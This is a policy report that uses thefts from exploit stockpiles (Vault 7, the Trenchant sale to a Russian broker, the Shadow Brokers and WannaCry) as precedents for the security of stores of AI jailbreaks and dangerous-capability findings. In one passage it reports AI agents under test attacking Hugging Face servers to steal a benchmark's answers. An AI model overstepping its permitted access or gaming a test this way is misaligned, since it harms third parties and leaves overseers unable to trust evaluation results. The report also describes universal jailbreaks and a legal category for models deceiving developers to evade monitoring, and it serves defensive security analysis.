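# Leaks of exploit and vulnerability stockpiles as precedent for stores of dangerous AI findings

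## Vulnerability stores and stores of AI findings

A vulnerability store is a collection of information on software flaws that the people running the software have not yet fixed. Some stores also hold working tools for exploiting those flaws. Intelligence agencies keep them for espionage, software makers keep them so their engineers know what to fix, and a few makers share part of theirs with security companies ahead of time. Intruders, employees and trusted partners have all taken or leaked material from such stores. In the best-known case, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools of the US National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017, and part of that material was used in the WannaCry outbreak.

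AI developers and testing organisations now hold collections that resemble stores of exploits and vulnerabilities. These collections contain ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and results from tests of how far a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Exploit and vulnerability stores have a long record of theft and leaks, so they are the obvious precedent for what might happen to the AI collections.

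### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

An invented example helps explain the terms. A company called Tallow sells appointment software to 400 clinics. A researcher testing a copy at home finds a way to make the program show one patient's records to another. The mistake in Tallow's code is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not permit. To convince Tallow's engineers, the researcher writes a few lines of code that fetch a single made-up record from the test copy. This code is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real and often stops well short of an attack. Working code that could take all of any clinic's records would be an exploit.

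Tallow doesn't know about the flaw yet, so no fix exists and the flaw is a zero-day, a term also used for an exploit that relies on such a flaw. The researcher could publish at once, sell the finding, or follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling Tallow privately and publishing only after a fix or a set period. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the established custom in security research as an embargo of a few months, during which the researcher may still warn other affected companies privately. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can warn them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has received reports since 1988, coordinated fixes among vendors and published advisories once the fixes were out.

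Tallow releases a patch on day 60, but it removes the vulnerability only from the machines that install it. Suppose 300 clinics install it within a month and 40 still have not a year later. An exploit works against those 40 as well as it did on the first day, and every attacker can now learn from Tallow's announcement that the flaw exists. The clinics would not have been safe if the researcher had kept quiet either, because somebody else might have found the same flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. The first finder would have had no reliable way of knowing.

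### Why organisations keep such stores

An agency that bought the Tallow flaw would want it to stay unfixed, because a patch would make it useless. Its store would hold usable attack tools for flaws the makers may not know about. A thief who copied the store would get a nearly ready-to-use attack on all 400 clinics. Work on a patch would start only when the agency told Tallow about the flaw or somebody traced attacks back to it.

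Tallow's own list of bugs has the opposite purpose. An entry might hold a description, a proof of concept, the engineers' notes and a severity rating. A thief may still have to write the exploit, and use it before the company finishes a repair that may already be under way. But the list can cover every product the company sells, ranked by severity, and many employees need to read it to do their jobs.

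Tallow might also run an early-warning programme, as Microsoft does. Shortly before releasing a patch, it would send technical details to firms that make antivirus and intrusion-detection products, so their products could recognise attacks from the day the patch came out. Each batch of details is most sensitive for a short time, until customers have installed the fix. The programme's weakness is that Tallow deliberately gives the details to outsiders, and one careless or dishonest recipient could leak them.

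### What an AI findings repository holds

An AI findings repository is a store of jailbreaks, dangerous-capability results and related reports, kept by a developer, an industry body or a government. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained or set it to refuse. Universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, are probably the most valuable to a thief. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). If universal jailbreaks are that plentiful, a thief may gain less from any one of them than from a zero-day.

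A dangerous-capability result is a test finding about how much a model can help someone cause serious harm. It resembles an intelligence assessment more than a bug report, because it may describe only what the model can do, without identifying a flaw.

Reports can also include harmful model output as evidence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the model's answers, including partly redacted guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A store that keeps such attachments unredacted holds harmful text as well as a means of producing it, and the text stays harmful even if the developer later fixes the model.

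Developers hold much of this material themselves. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both pay outside researchers for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks it has already resolved. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets anyone submit without such an agreement and report the same finding to other affected developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have, but that does not show what their own staff collect.

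Testing firms are the other large holders. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models, advertises 8.5 million conversations from red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test it. The tracker publishes scores, but Gray Swan keeps the test items private. The company says it does this to keep them out of models' training data, a concern about valid measurement that has little to do with theft.

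Work on a central store for outsiders' reports has only begun. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard flaw reports to every affected company. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would also grade submissions and host shared datasets for training safeguards. Any such body would gather in one place findings that separate companies and researchers now hold.

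### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing arrangement

The nearest thing to a common repository today belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 28 March 2025 it made public a voluntary agreement among all its member firms, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may share information in three categories:

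- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, with jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with training data) among the examples;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including information about who might be behind such attempts;
- "capabilities of concern", such as abilities that bear on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations or a model acting autonomously.

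In traditional security terms, the information shared under the agreement combines a bug list, threat intelligence and capability assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the only nine purposes for which recipients may use it. All are tied to safety and security, and they include testing models, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents, detecting misuse and generating synthetic training data to close known safety gaps. These rules bind the companies that signed but don't prevent theft. They may even increase the number of places from which the information could be stolen, since a jailbreak used for evaluation, monitoring and training at six companies has probably left copies with several teams at each. The Forum has not published how members handle those copies.

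The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, dated 16 February 2026, reports that members had shared information ranging "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". The plural "repositories" suggests that firms exchanged whole collections, but the Forum did not give their number, size or severity, or say whether a central copy exists. It credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, also without figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information on how much the members use the channel.

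There is little public information about the Frontier Model Forum's security. The Forum describes its "legal and technical infrastructure" as supporting secure, confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. Neither its three statements nor the *FMF Information Sharing* page that links to them describes where the material is stored, how many people at each firm can open it, whether anyone logs their access or when copies are deleted. They also mention no outside audit and no duty to tell the other members about a breach. The controls may be strong, and an organisation has good reason to keep some of these details from attackers. But outsiders cannot judge the controls without more information, and a published audit opinion would reveal little that attackers could use.

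The arrangement is also likely to grow. In February 2026 the Forum planned to pilot sharing with frontier companies outside its membership and to circulate material too sensitive for public release. By May it was also exploring sharing with governments, and it intended to "develop, host and distribute" a wider range of safety tools. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to deploy. Defenders need such a scale to decide what to fix first, but the grades would also show anyone who stole the collection which jailbreaks were most severe.

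### Incident reports that the law sends to government

Statutes have begun to create stores of a different kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and obliges them to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of incident:

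- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

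A developer must report within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The required report covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include a jailbreak's text. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send summaries, by default every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are probably more sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could learn something from them about systems the public has never seen.

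Both sorts of document are exempt from California's public-records law. For reports about internal use, the Office must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the files from unauthorised access. The reporting section does not require this for other incident reports, and it sets no date for deleting anything. The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where the public can reach the reporting system, offers a secure portal for confidential submissions but does not describe how the Office stores them.

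SB 53 also makes developers keep a store of their own. They may redact the safety documents they publish, on grounds that include public safety and cybersecurity, but must retain the unredacted information for five years.

California's collection of incident reports may still be small, because the thresholds for reporting are high. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part, and that a state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Lawyers at LawAI, a legal research group, found that three of the four categories of reportable incident did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI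 laws that also cover incident reporting, according to the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) want California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. That aim is reasonable, but meeting it would make the state's files a more valuable target for theft.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Under Article 55 they must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 78 requires the authorities to maintain confidentiality, put effective cybersecurity measures in place and delete data they no longer need. California's reporting section has no such requirement to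 delete data.

### What the cases have to answer

Tallow could respond to a theft of its bug list by quickly releasing patches and pressing the clinics to install them. An AI developer can change a model that runs on its own servers, although how fully it can close a jailbreak is in dispute, and it cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Nor can it take back a dangerous-capability result from someone who has read it. The past breaches are therefore useful as precedents to the extent that they show who could take a store's contents, what the takers gained that they could not easily have found themselves, and whether anyone could remove the danger afterwards.

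## Thefts by insiders: what the CIA inquiry and court records show

Insiders carried out two of the best-documented thefts from exploit stores. In 2016 a software developer at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) copied the working files of the unit that builds its hacking tools, and WikiLeaks later published part of them under the name Vault 7. The CIA investigated the loss and wrote an unusually blunt report. Between 2022 and 2025 an executive at Trenchant, a company that develops exploits for the US government and its allies, sold eight components of its products to a Russian broker. Both insiders were prosecuted, and the court records document who took the files much better than they document the resulting harm.

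### A theft that the CIA missed for a year

The CIA learned of its loss on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had tools from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*, dated 17 October 2017, sets out what investigators could reconstruct. They concluded that an employee had taken the material in spring 2016, and they called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history.

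The task force estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data were stolen. The range is wide because the Center's software development network, DevLAN, did not monitor what its users did, so the task force had to rely partly on what it called "educated assumptions" about the scope and timing of the theft.

By October WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools. It had released user guides, training guides and a limited amount of code. The material came from two parts of DevLAN: Confluence, where developers shared documents, and Stash, which held source code. The task force believed that WikiLeaks had everything in both, so the public has probably seen only part of what WikiLeaks received.

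The task force wrote that the CIA might still have been unaware of the loss if the thief had passed the data to a foreign state that did not publish it. The same was true of most data on the agency's "mission systems", the computers that operational units run for themselves. Such thefts probably happen more often than the known cases suggest, because an intelligence service that steals exploits would rather use them than announce that it has them. Likewise, an AI developer's statement that nobody has stolen its jailbreak collection is weak evidence unless the developer can detect a theft.

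### Security failings on a certified network

The task force called day-to-day security at the Center "woefully lax". For example, users of DevLAN shared administrator passwords. An administrator can usually open other people's files and change access permissions, so this gave those powers to people whose jobs may not have required them. Sharing passwords would also hinder any later investigation, because a log entry for a shared account does not show who was using it.

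The Center had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments that only the people working on a particular tool could open. Old data also stayed available to users indefinitely. One person could therefore reach years of the unit's work, even if their current job needed only a single project. The Center also had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives, so a user could carry the files out.

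DevLAN had no user activity monitoring, which would have recorded what people did and could have flagged unusual behaviour such as bulk copying. It also lacked a robust audit of its servers. The task force thought these two measures could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. "Possibly" seems right, since detecting a theft in progress stops it only if somebody responds in time.

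The Center had also concentrated on building tools without preparing "mitigation packages" in case outsiders learned of them. Such a package would presumably set out which operations to stop, whom to warn and how to replace the exposed tool. For a store of jailbreaks, the equivalent might be filters ready to switch on as soon as the collection leaks.

The agency had also missed warning signs about people. Its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices did not always share what they knew with one another or with line managers. Frequent security reviews covered staff with special privileges on the main office network, but not those with similar privileges on mission systems, including the developers of hacking tools.

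The CIA had certified and accredited DevLAN, and the task force accepted the Center's point that the network met every agency requirement at the time of the theft. Those requirements were weaker for mission systems such as DevLAN than for the main office network, and the units that owned mission systems could largely decide how to police themselves. The task force found that no single officer had the power to ensure that all CIA systems were built secure and stayed secure, so nobody was accountable when a system was insecure. It also thought it unfair to blame the Center's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft.

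Senator Ron Wyden, who published a redacted version of the report in June 2020, traced the problem to Congress. According to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*, lawmakers had exempted intelligence agencies from the baseline cybersecurity rules that bind the rest of the federal government because they expected those agencies to exceed them. Wyden called the exemption a mistake. Similarly, outsiders would learn something from a published audit opinion on the Frontier Model Forum's sharing arrangement only if they could also see the standard the auditor applied.

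The CIA removed large parts of the report from the public version, which does not name the employee. Still, the investigators could question staff and examine systems that no outsider could reach, and they were writing for the agency's own leadership. Their admissions about security deserve considerable trust, because the CIA had no obvious reason to make itself look worse than it was. Readers have much less evidence about the damage.

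### Why the finished tools may have escaped

DevLAN also held a "Gold" folder, which contained the final versions of all the tools the Center had developed, with their source code. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive. The task force nonetheless judged, with moderate confidence, that the Gold folder was not in it, and gave three reasons:

- the folder was better protected than the rest of the network;
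- WikiLeaks had published code from Stash, although Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use;
- the folder came to several terabytes, which made it harder to export.

The point about WikiLeaks is some evidence that the folder was not taken, though not very strong, since an organisation can hold back its best material. It does not explain why a thief would have left the finished tools behind. The two candidate explanations are protection and size, and they have very different implications for anyone designing a store.

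Rough copying times help in weighing these explanations. At 100 megabytes a second, a plausible speed for an external hard drive, copying 180 gigabytes takes half an hour, four terabytes about 11 hours, and 34 terabytes nearly four days. If the thief took close to the lower estimate, several terabytes of finished tools cannot have been among the files, and the thief may have left them because they would have taken too long to copy. If the thief took close to the upper estimate, size was evidently not much of an obstacle, and protection becomes the better explanation. The task force could not say which estimate was more accurate, and the passage on the Gold folder does not describe how its protection differed. The case is therefore only suggestive evidence that extra protection inside a weak network works.

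Size would not protect a store of jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is usually a piece of text. Ten thousand of them at ten kilobytes each would fill 100 megabytes, which the same drive could copy in a second. The Gold folder is therefore an encouraging precedent for a repository of AI findings only to the extent that its protections, rather than its size, kept it safe.

The task force recommended extra security for zero-day exploits and offensive tools, including the separation of "knowledge, tools, and people" and strict need-to-know access.

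### The case against Joshua Schulte

Prosecutors identified the employee as Joshua Schulte, a developer who worked at the Center from 2012 to 2016 and was for a time an administrator of one of the servers used to build tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, published in February 2024, gives the prosecutors' account. Managers moved Schulte to another branch in March 2016 after he had disputes with a colleague. The following month, he used administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost in the move.

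Managers noticed, gave Schulte a warning and ordered that administrator rights be moved from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session before losing those rights, and on 20 April, after colleagues had gone home, used it to copy the Center's development archives from the backups. Schulte then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. Prosecutors said WikiLeaks had the material by 5 May.

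These details complicate the task force's account of an unmonitored network, because the Center did catch an abuse of privileges and responded within days. The response failed because it left a session running and because the person it targeted could still erase the evidence. Better monitoring would have helped only if administrators had been unable to tamper with its records.

Schulte denied the theft. In interviews with the FBI in March 2017, he described other ways the files could have left the CIA, and prosecutors later called these accounts lies. Shared passwords and missing records on DevLAN made such a defence easier to raise because they made it harder to rule out another culprit. At the first trial, in March 2020, a jury convicted Schulte only of contempt of court and making false statements, and the espionage charges ended in a mistrial. In July 2022 a second jury convicted him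 on eight counts of gathering and passing on defence information and related computer offences. A third trial, in September 2023, concerned child sexual abuse images that FBI agents had found on his home computer.

The 40-year sentence covers all three sets of convictions, although Newsday reported that most of it was for the leak. Schulte's lawyers had asked for nine years, and the court's probation officers had recommended 30.

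The second verdict settles, as far as a criminal court can, that Schulte took the files and sent them to WikiLeaks. The jury did not have to decide how much he took, and the official accounts of the amount do not quite match. The U.S. Department of Justice described what he took as the Center's entire tool development archives, which sounds broader than the contents of Stash and Confluence. Its announcement does not mention the Gold folder. The task force's judgement is more specific and remains the better guide, though it dates from 2017 and the prosecutors had several more years to investigate.

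Accounts of the damage differ more sharply. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, put its staff at risk and immediately hurt its ability to collect intelligence. A former deputy director of the agency testified that it was a "digital Pearl Harbor". But Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) described the leaks as largely inconsequential, because most of the documents were instruction manuals for old tools. Judge Jesse Furman had no doubt that the damage was massive but, according to Newsday, thought its full extent would probably never be known.

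The two views may be compatible. A manual is of limited use to a criminal who wants a working exploit, but it can show a foreign government what to look for on its own computers, after which the CIA has to abandon the tool and perhaps the operation. On this reading, the main harm from Vault 7 was the CIA's loss of secrecy. The prosecutors' announcement mentions no attack by outsiders using the files, which sets the case apart from the Shadow Brokers release. A leak of dangerous-capability results that contain no method might resemble Vault 7 in this respect, whereas leaked jailbreaks would be usable immediately.

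### An executive who oversaw the leak inquiry

Getting into Trenchant's network was harder than copying files from DevLAN. Trenchant belongs to L3Harris, an American defence contractor, which formed it in 2018 from two Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. It kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, one with no internet connection, so an outside hacker could not simply log in from abroad.

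Peter Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, before joining one of Trenchant's predecessors by 2016. He became general manager of Trenchant in October 2024. The fullest account of the case is in the journalist Kim Zetter's publication Zero Day. Its article *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all activity, logs and data on the secure network. He copied code from the network in Washington and in Sydney to a portable hard drive, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to Trenchant or to him as the seller.

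The sales began in April 2022, when Williams used the name John Taylor to contact Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys zero-day exploits and advertises the Russian government as a customer. The first contract was worth about $240,000, and one signed in December 2023 was worth $2 million. Together, the contracts were worth more than $4 million, of which Williams received about $1.3 million.

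Part of the money was for maintenance. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that the broker promised further payments for as long as an exploit kept working, and for updates that made it work again after a patch. In one deal Williams agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Patching helps less when the thief still works for the exploit's developer and can supply the next version. An insider at an AI company could presumably send a buyer a new jailbreak each time the safeguards changed.

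Williams may also have written some of the stolen code. Court papers refer to "code he wrote and sold", which he later recognised in use by a broker in South Korea. Restrictions on copying files do little to stop someone who can rewrite the contents from memory. This applies at least as strongly to jailbreaks, which are often short enough to remember in outline.

Trenchant learned of the theft from the FBI. In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant confirmed this and opened an internal inquiry overseen by Williams. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly used an air-gapped device to go online.

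In February 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that the company suspected them of working for another firm and was suspending them. Trenchant later dismissed the developer, who learned from colleagues that the company suspected a theft of Chrome browser exploits. The developer told the news site TechCrunch that this made no sense because they had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Williams may have deliberately directed suspicion at a subordinate. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* notes that the court documents do not address this.

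Williams kept selling, signing a $500,000 contract in June 2025 and delivering the code days before a first interview with the FBI. At that interview, on 2 July, Williams told the agents that the thief was most likely someone with access to the secure network who had copied files to a portable device. On 6 August the agents presented payment records and contracts, and Williams confessed to using that method.

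An air gap did not stop a person whose job included using the network, and the logs did not help while the thief was one of the people entitled to review them. Schulte had deleted logs, which Williams had no need to do, at least while in a position to oversee the company's investigation. Both organisations discovered the theft because the stolen material appeared elsewhere. A leaked jailbreak might be harder to recognise than leaked software, because rediscovery or rewording could also explain its appearance.

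Tom Uren, who writes on security policy, thought the episode almost as serious as a leak from an intelligence agency in the Five Eyes, the alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, argued against restricting private exploit developers. Agencies want exploits for different purposes and are reluctant to share them. The NSA may want to keep a method secret for years, while the FBI may have to defend its methods in court. Many smaller agencies cannot build their own exploits. Uren expected governments to ask contractors for stricter personnel checks instead. That is reasonable for exploits, which governments will keep buying, but Williams's background would have looked excellent to most people checking it.

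### What the guilty plea left unsettled

Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison; prosecutors had wanted nine years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted taking eight "cyber-exploit components" meant only for the US government and selected allies. Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris was accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

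Williams's guilty plea is good evidence for the acts he admitted, and the contracts and payment records support it. But there was no trial, so no witness had to explain in public how Trenchant controlled access or why it had put Williams in charge of the inquiry. Prosecutors referred to the eight components only as Items 1 to 8 and never said what software they attacked, so outsiders cannot check whether its makers have fixed the flaws.

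The harm is just as hard to judge. A prosecutor, Jeanine Pirro, said the tools would have let Russia into millions of devices. When Williams pleaded guilty, the US Department of Justice quoted her as saying that foreign actors had "likely" used the exploits against many victims. Williams's lawyer replied that these were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had picked the ones least likely to do harm, and that prosecutors had no evidence that he intended to supply the Russian government. The court sealed the statements in which Trenchant and the US intelligence agencies described the damage, and the judge closed part of the sentencing hearing so that the parties could discuss them. The defence complained that it had received a summary of the losses only the day before.

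Even the best-known figure, a loss of $35 million to Trenchant, has a weak basis, because it comes from what Williams told the FBI two of the tools were worth. Prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution, but Zero Day reports that the judge later ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million in the plea agreement. Restitution went to the employer, and a company's lost sales are a poor measure of the harm to people whose devices were attacked, so the smaller sum doesn't show that the thefts did little harm.

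There is firmer evidence that the tools were passed on. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and said the company had resold stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it did not name. The others it sanctioned included Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang, which officials accused of helping Zelenyuk. Together with the code that surfaced in South Korea, this makes it very likely that the tools reached others after Williams's first buyer.

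### The suspected link to the Coruna iPhone kit

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Coruna* (2026), which describes a set of iPhone exploits that had passed through at least three groups. According to the report, the set, which its developers apparently called Coruna, contained 23 exploits that worked against versions of the iPhone's operating system released between September 2019 and December 2023.

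Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits on visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had placed the whole kit on many fake financial websites, where it attacked iPhone users regardless of location and searched for cryptocurrency to steal. The kit did not work on the current version of iOS, so the criminals were targeting phones that had missed about two years of updates, and evidently thought there were enough of them to justify the effort.

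The case for an American origin comes mainly from people who know the industry. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes the phone-security company iVerify, which judged from similarities in the code that these were "very likely" US government tools. It also relays a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. Both had known the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss their work.

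Researchers at Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, compared Coruna with the exploits from Operation Triangulation, an iPhone espionage campaign whose tools they had discovered in 2023. They concluded that the exploits attacking the core of the operating system had the same author in both, and that two of Coruna's were written after the campaign became public. This makes it unlikely that someone simply assembled Coruna from published research on Triangulation, but it does not identify the author.

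Linking Coruna to Williams takes further inference, and the evidence is circumstantial. The dates fit, since Williams was selling to Operation Zero throughout the last 20 months covered by the exploits and for another year and a half. Operation Zero resold some of what it bought, and a suspected Russian group later had Coruna. But no public court document connects Coruna with any of the eight items. The first user that Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, which is not the most obvious destination for something sold to a Russian broker. Google Threat Intelligence Group called the route "unclear" and suggested an active market in second-hand exploits.

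Such a kit can also spread without being stolen from its developer, because anyone who uses an exploit sends a copy of it to the target. Google obtained the full kit by collecting it from the criminals' websites, and a capable group could have captured Coruna from an earlier user in the same way. If the two former employees are right about what they saw, Trenchant probably wrote part of Coruna. It is not known whether Williams sold it, and the sealed statements may be the only documents that show whether he did.

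## The Shadow Brokers release and the damage measured after WannaCry

Most claims about the harm from the Vault 7 and Trenchant thefts come from interested parties. A better estimate is possible for the tools that the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017, because the WannaCry outbreak used one of them and two groups of investigators later measured its effects on English hospitals. Nobody has publicly established how the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the tools or who the Shadow Brokers were.

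### Nine months from first post to outbreak

On 13 August 2016, a new Twitter account in the Shadow Brokers' name announced an auction of stolen NSA hacking tools and posted a free sample. People inside the agency could tell immediately that the sample was genuine, according to a November 2017 New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. The tools attacked network equipment from Cisco, Fortinet and other makers. In January 2017, the group advertised a set of Windows tools and published their names but not their code.

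| Date | Event | Distance from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish a first sample | 213 days before |
| January 2017 | The group lists Windows tools for sale | about two months before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch MS17-010 | – |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes EternalBlue and other Windows tools | 31 days after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 days after |

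EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit that could take over an unpatched Windows computer across a network. Microsoft warned in *MS17-010* (2017), its notice for the patch, that the worst of the flaws the patch fixed could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. The WannaCry ransomware locked victims' files and demanded payment, and it used EternalBlue to copy itself from one vulnerable machine to the next.

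The April release was close to 300 megabytes, according to a news report quoted by Snopes (2017). It held ready-to-run exploits for many Windows versions, a program for managing them, and evidence of operations against SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages. Someone could copy all of it to a portable drive in about three seconds, so it lacked the protection that the CIA's Gold folder may have had from its larger size.

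### Why the patch did not prevent the outbreak

The patch had been available for 59 days before WannaCry, and it worked. But many computers around the world still did not have it, as Microsoft acknowledged in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017).

The March notices gave administrators little reason to install the MS17-010 patch first. Microsoft had delayed its February updates, so two months' worth arrived together in 18 bulletins. The security company Trend Micro highlighted a different bulletin in its summary of the release and mentioned MS17-010 as a second update for the same part of Windows. Two days after the patch came out, the US government's computer emergency team issued a notice, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), which encouraged users to install the patch and warned that an attacker could take control of an affected system. The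 notice did not mention that anyone had stolen a working exploit.

The best evidence on why organisations failed to patch comes from *Investigation* (2017), a report on England's health service by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. NHS Digital, which ran IT for the health service, had sent hospitals critical alerts about patching in March and April. But it could not order a hospital to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether hospitals had followed its advice. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and similar services, and none had passed.

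Old software was a smaller part of the problem than early coverage suggested. NHS Digital told the auditors that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Some machines ran Windows XP, a 16-year-old system that Microsoft no longer routinely patched, and the company released a fix for it only on the day after the outbreak began. NHS Digital also said that hospitals could have kept WannaCry out by managing their internet-facing firewalls, whether or not they had patched.

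After Microsoft released its patch on 14 March, a skilled person could have compared the old and new code, worked out the flaw and tried to write an exploit. The Shadow Brokers leak on 14 April let anyone download the NSA's finished exploit. This saved the makers of WannaCry a good deal of work, and perhaps gave them something they could not have built. It is unknown how soon a comparable attack would have come without the leak.

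The outbreak was also unusually short. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking further devices. The damage measured afterwards came from less than a day of effective spread, so it is a poor guide to the worst such a leak could do.

The 59-day gap is a closer precedent for AI models whose weights people have downloaded than for hosted ones, because each person running a copy decides whether to replace it.

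### How the NSA lost the tools

The earliest detailed account is Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), which cites four people with direct knowledge of the investigation. They said investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA employee or contractor had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer during an operation in about 2013, and that Russian hackers had found them. The person had admitted the error soon afterwards and had since left the agency. Investigators had not ruled out that the person left the tools there on purpose.

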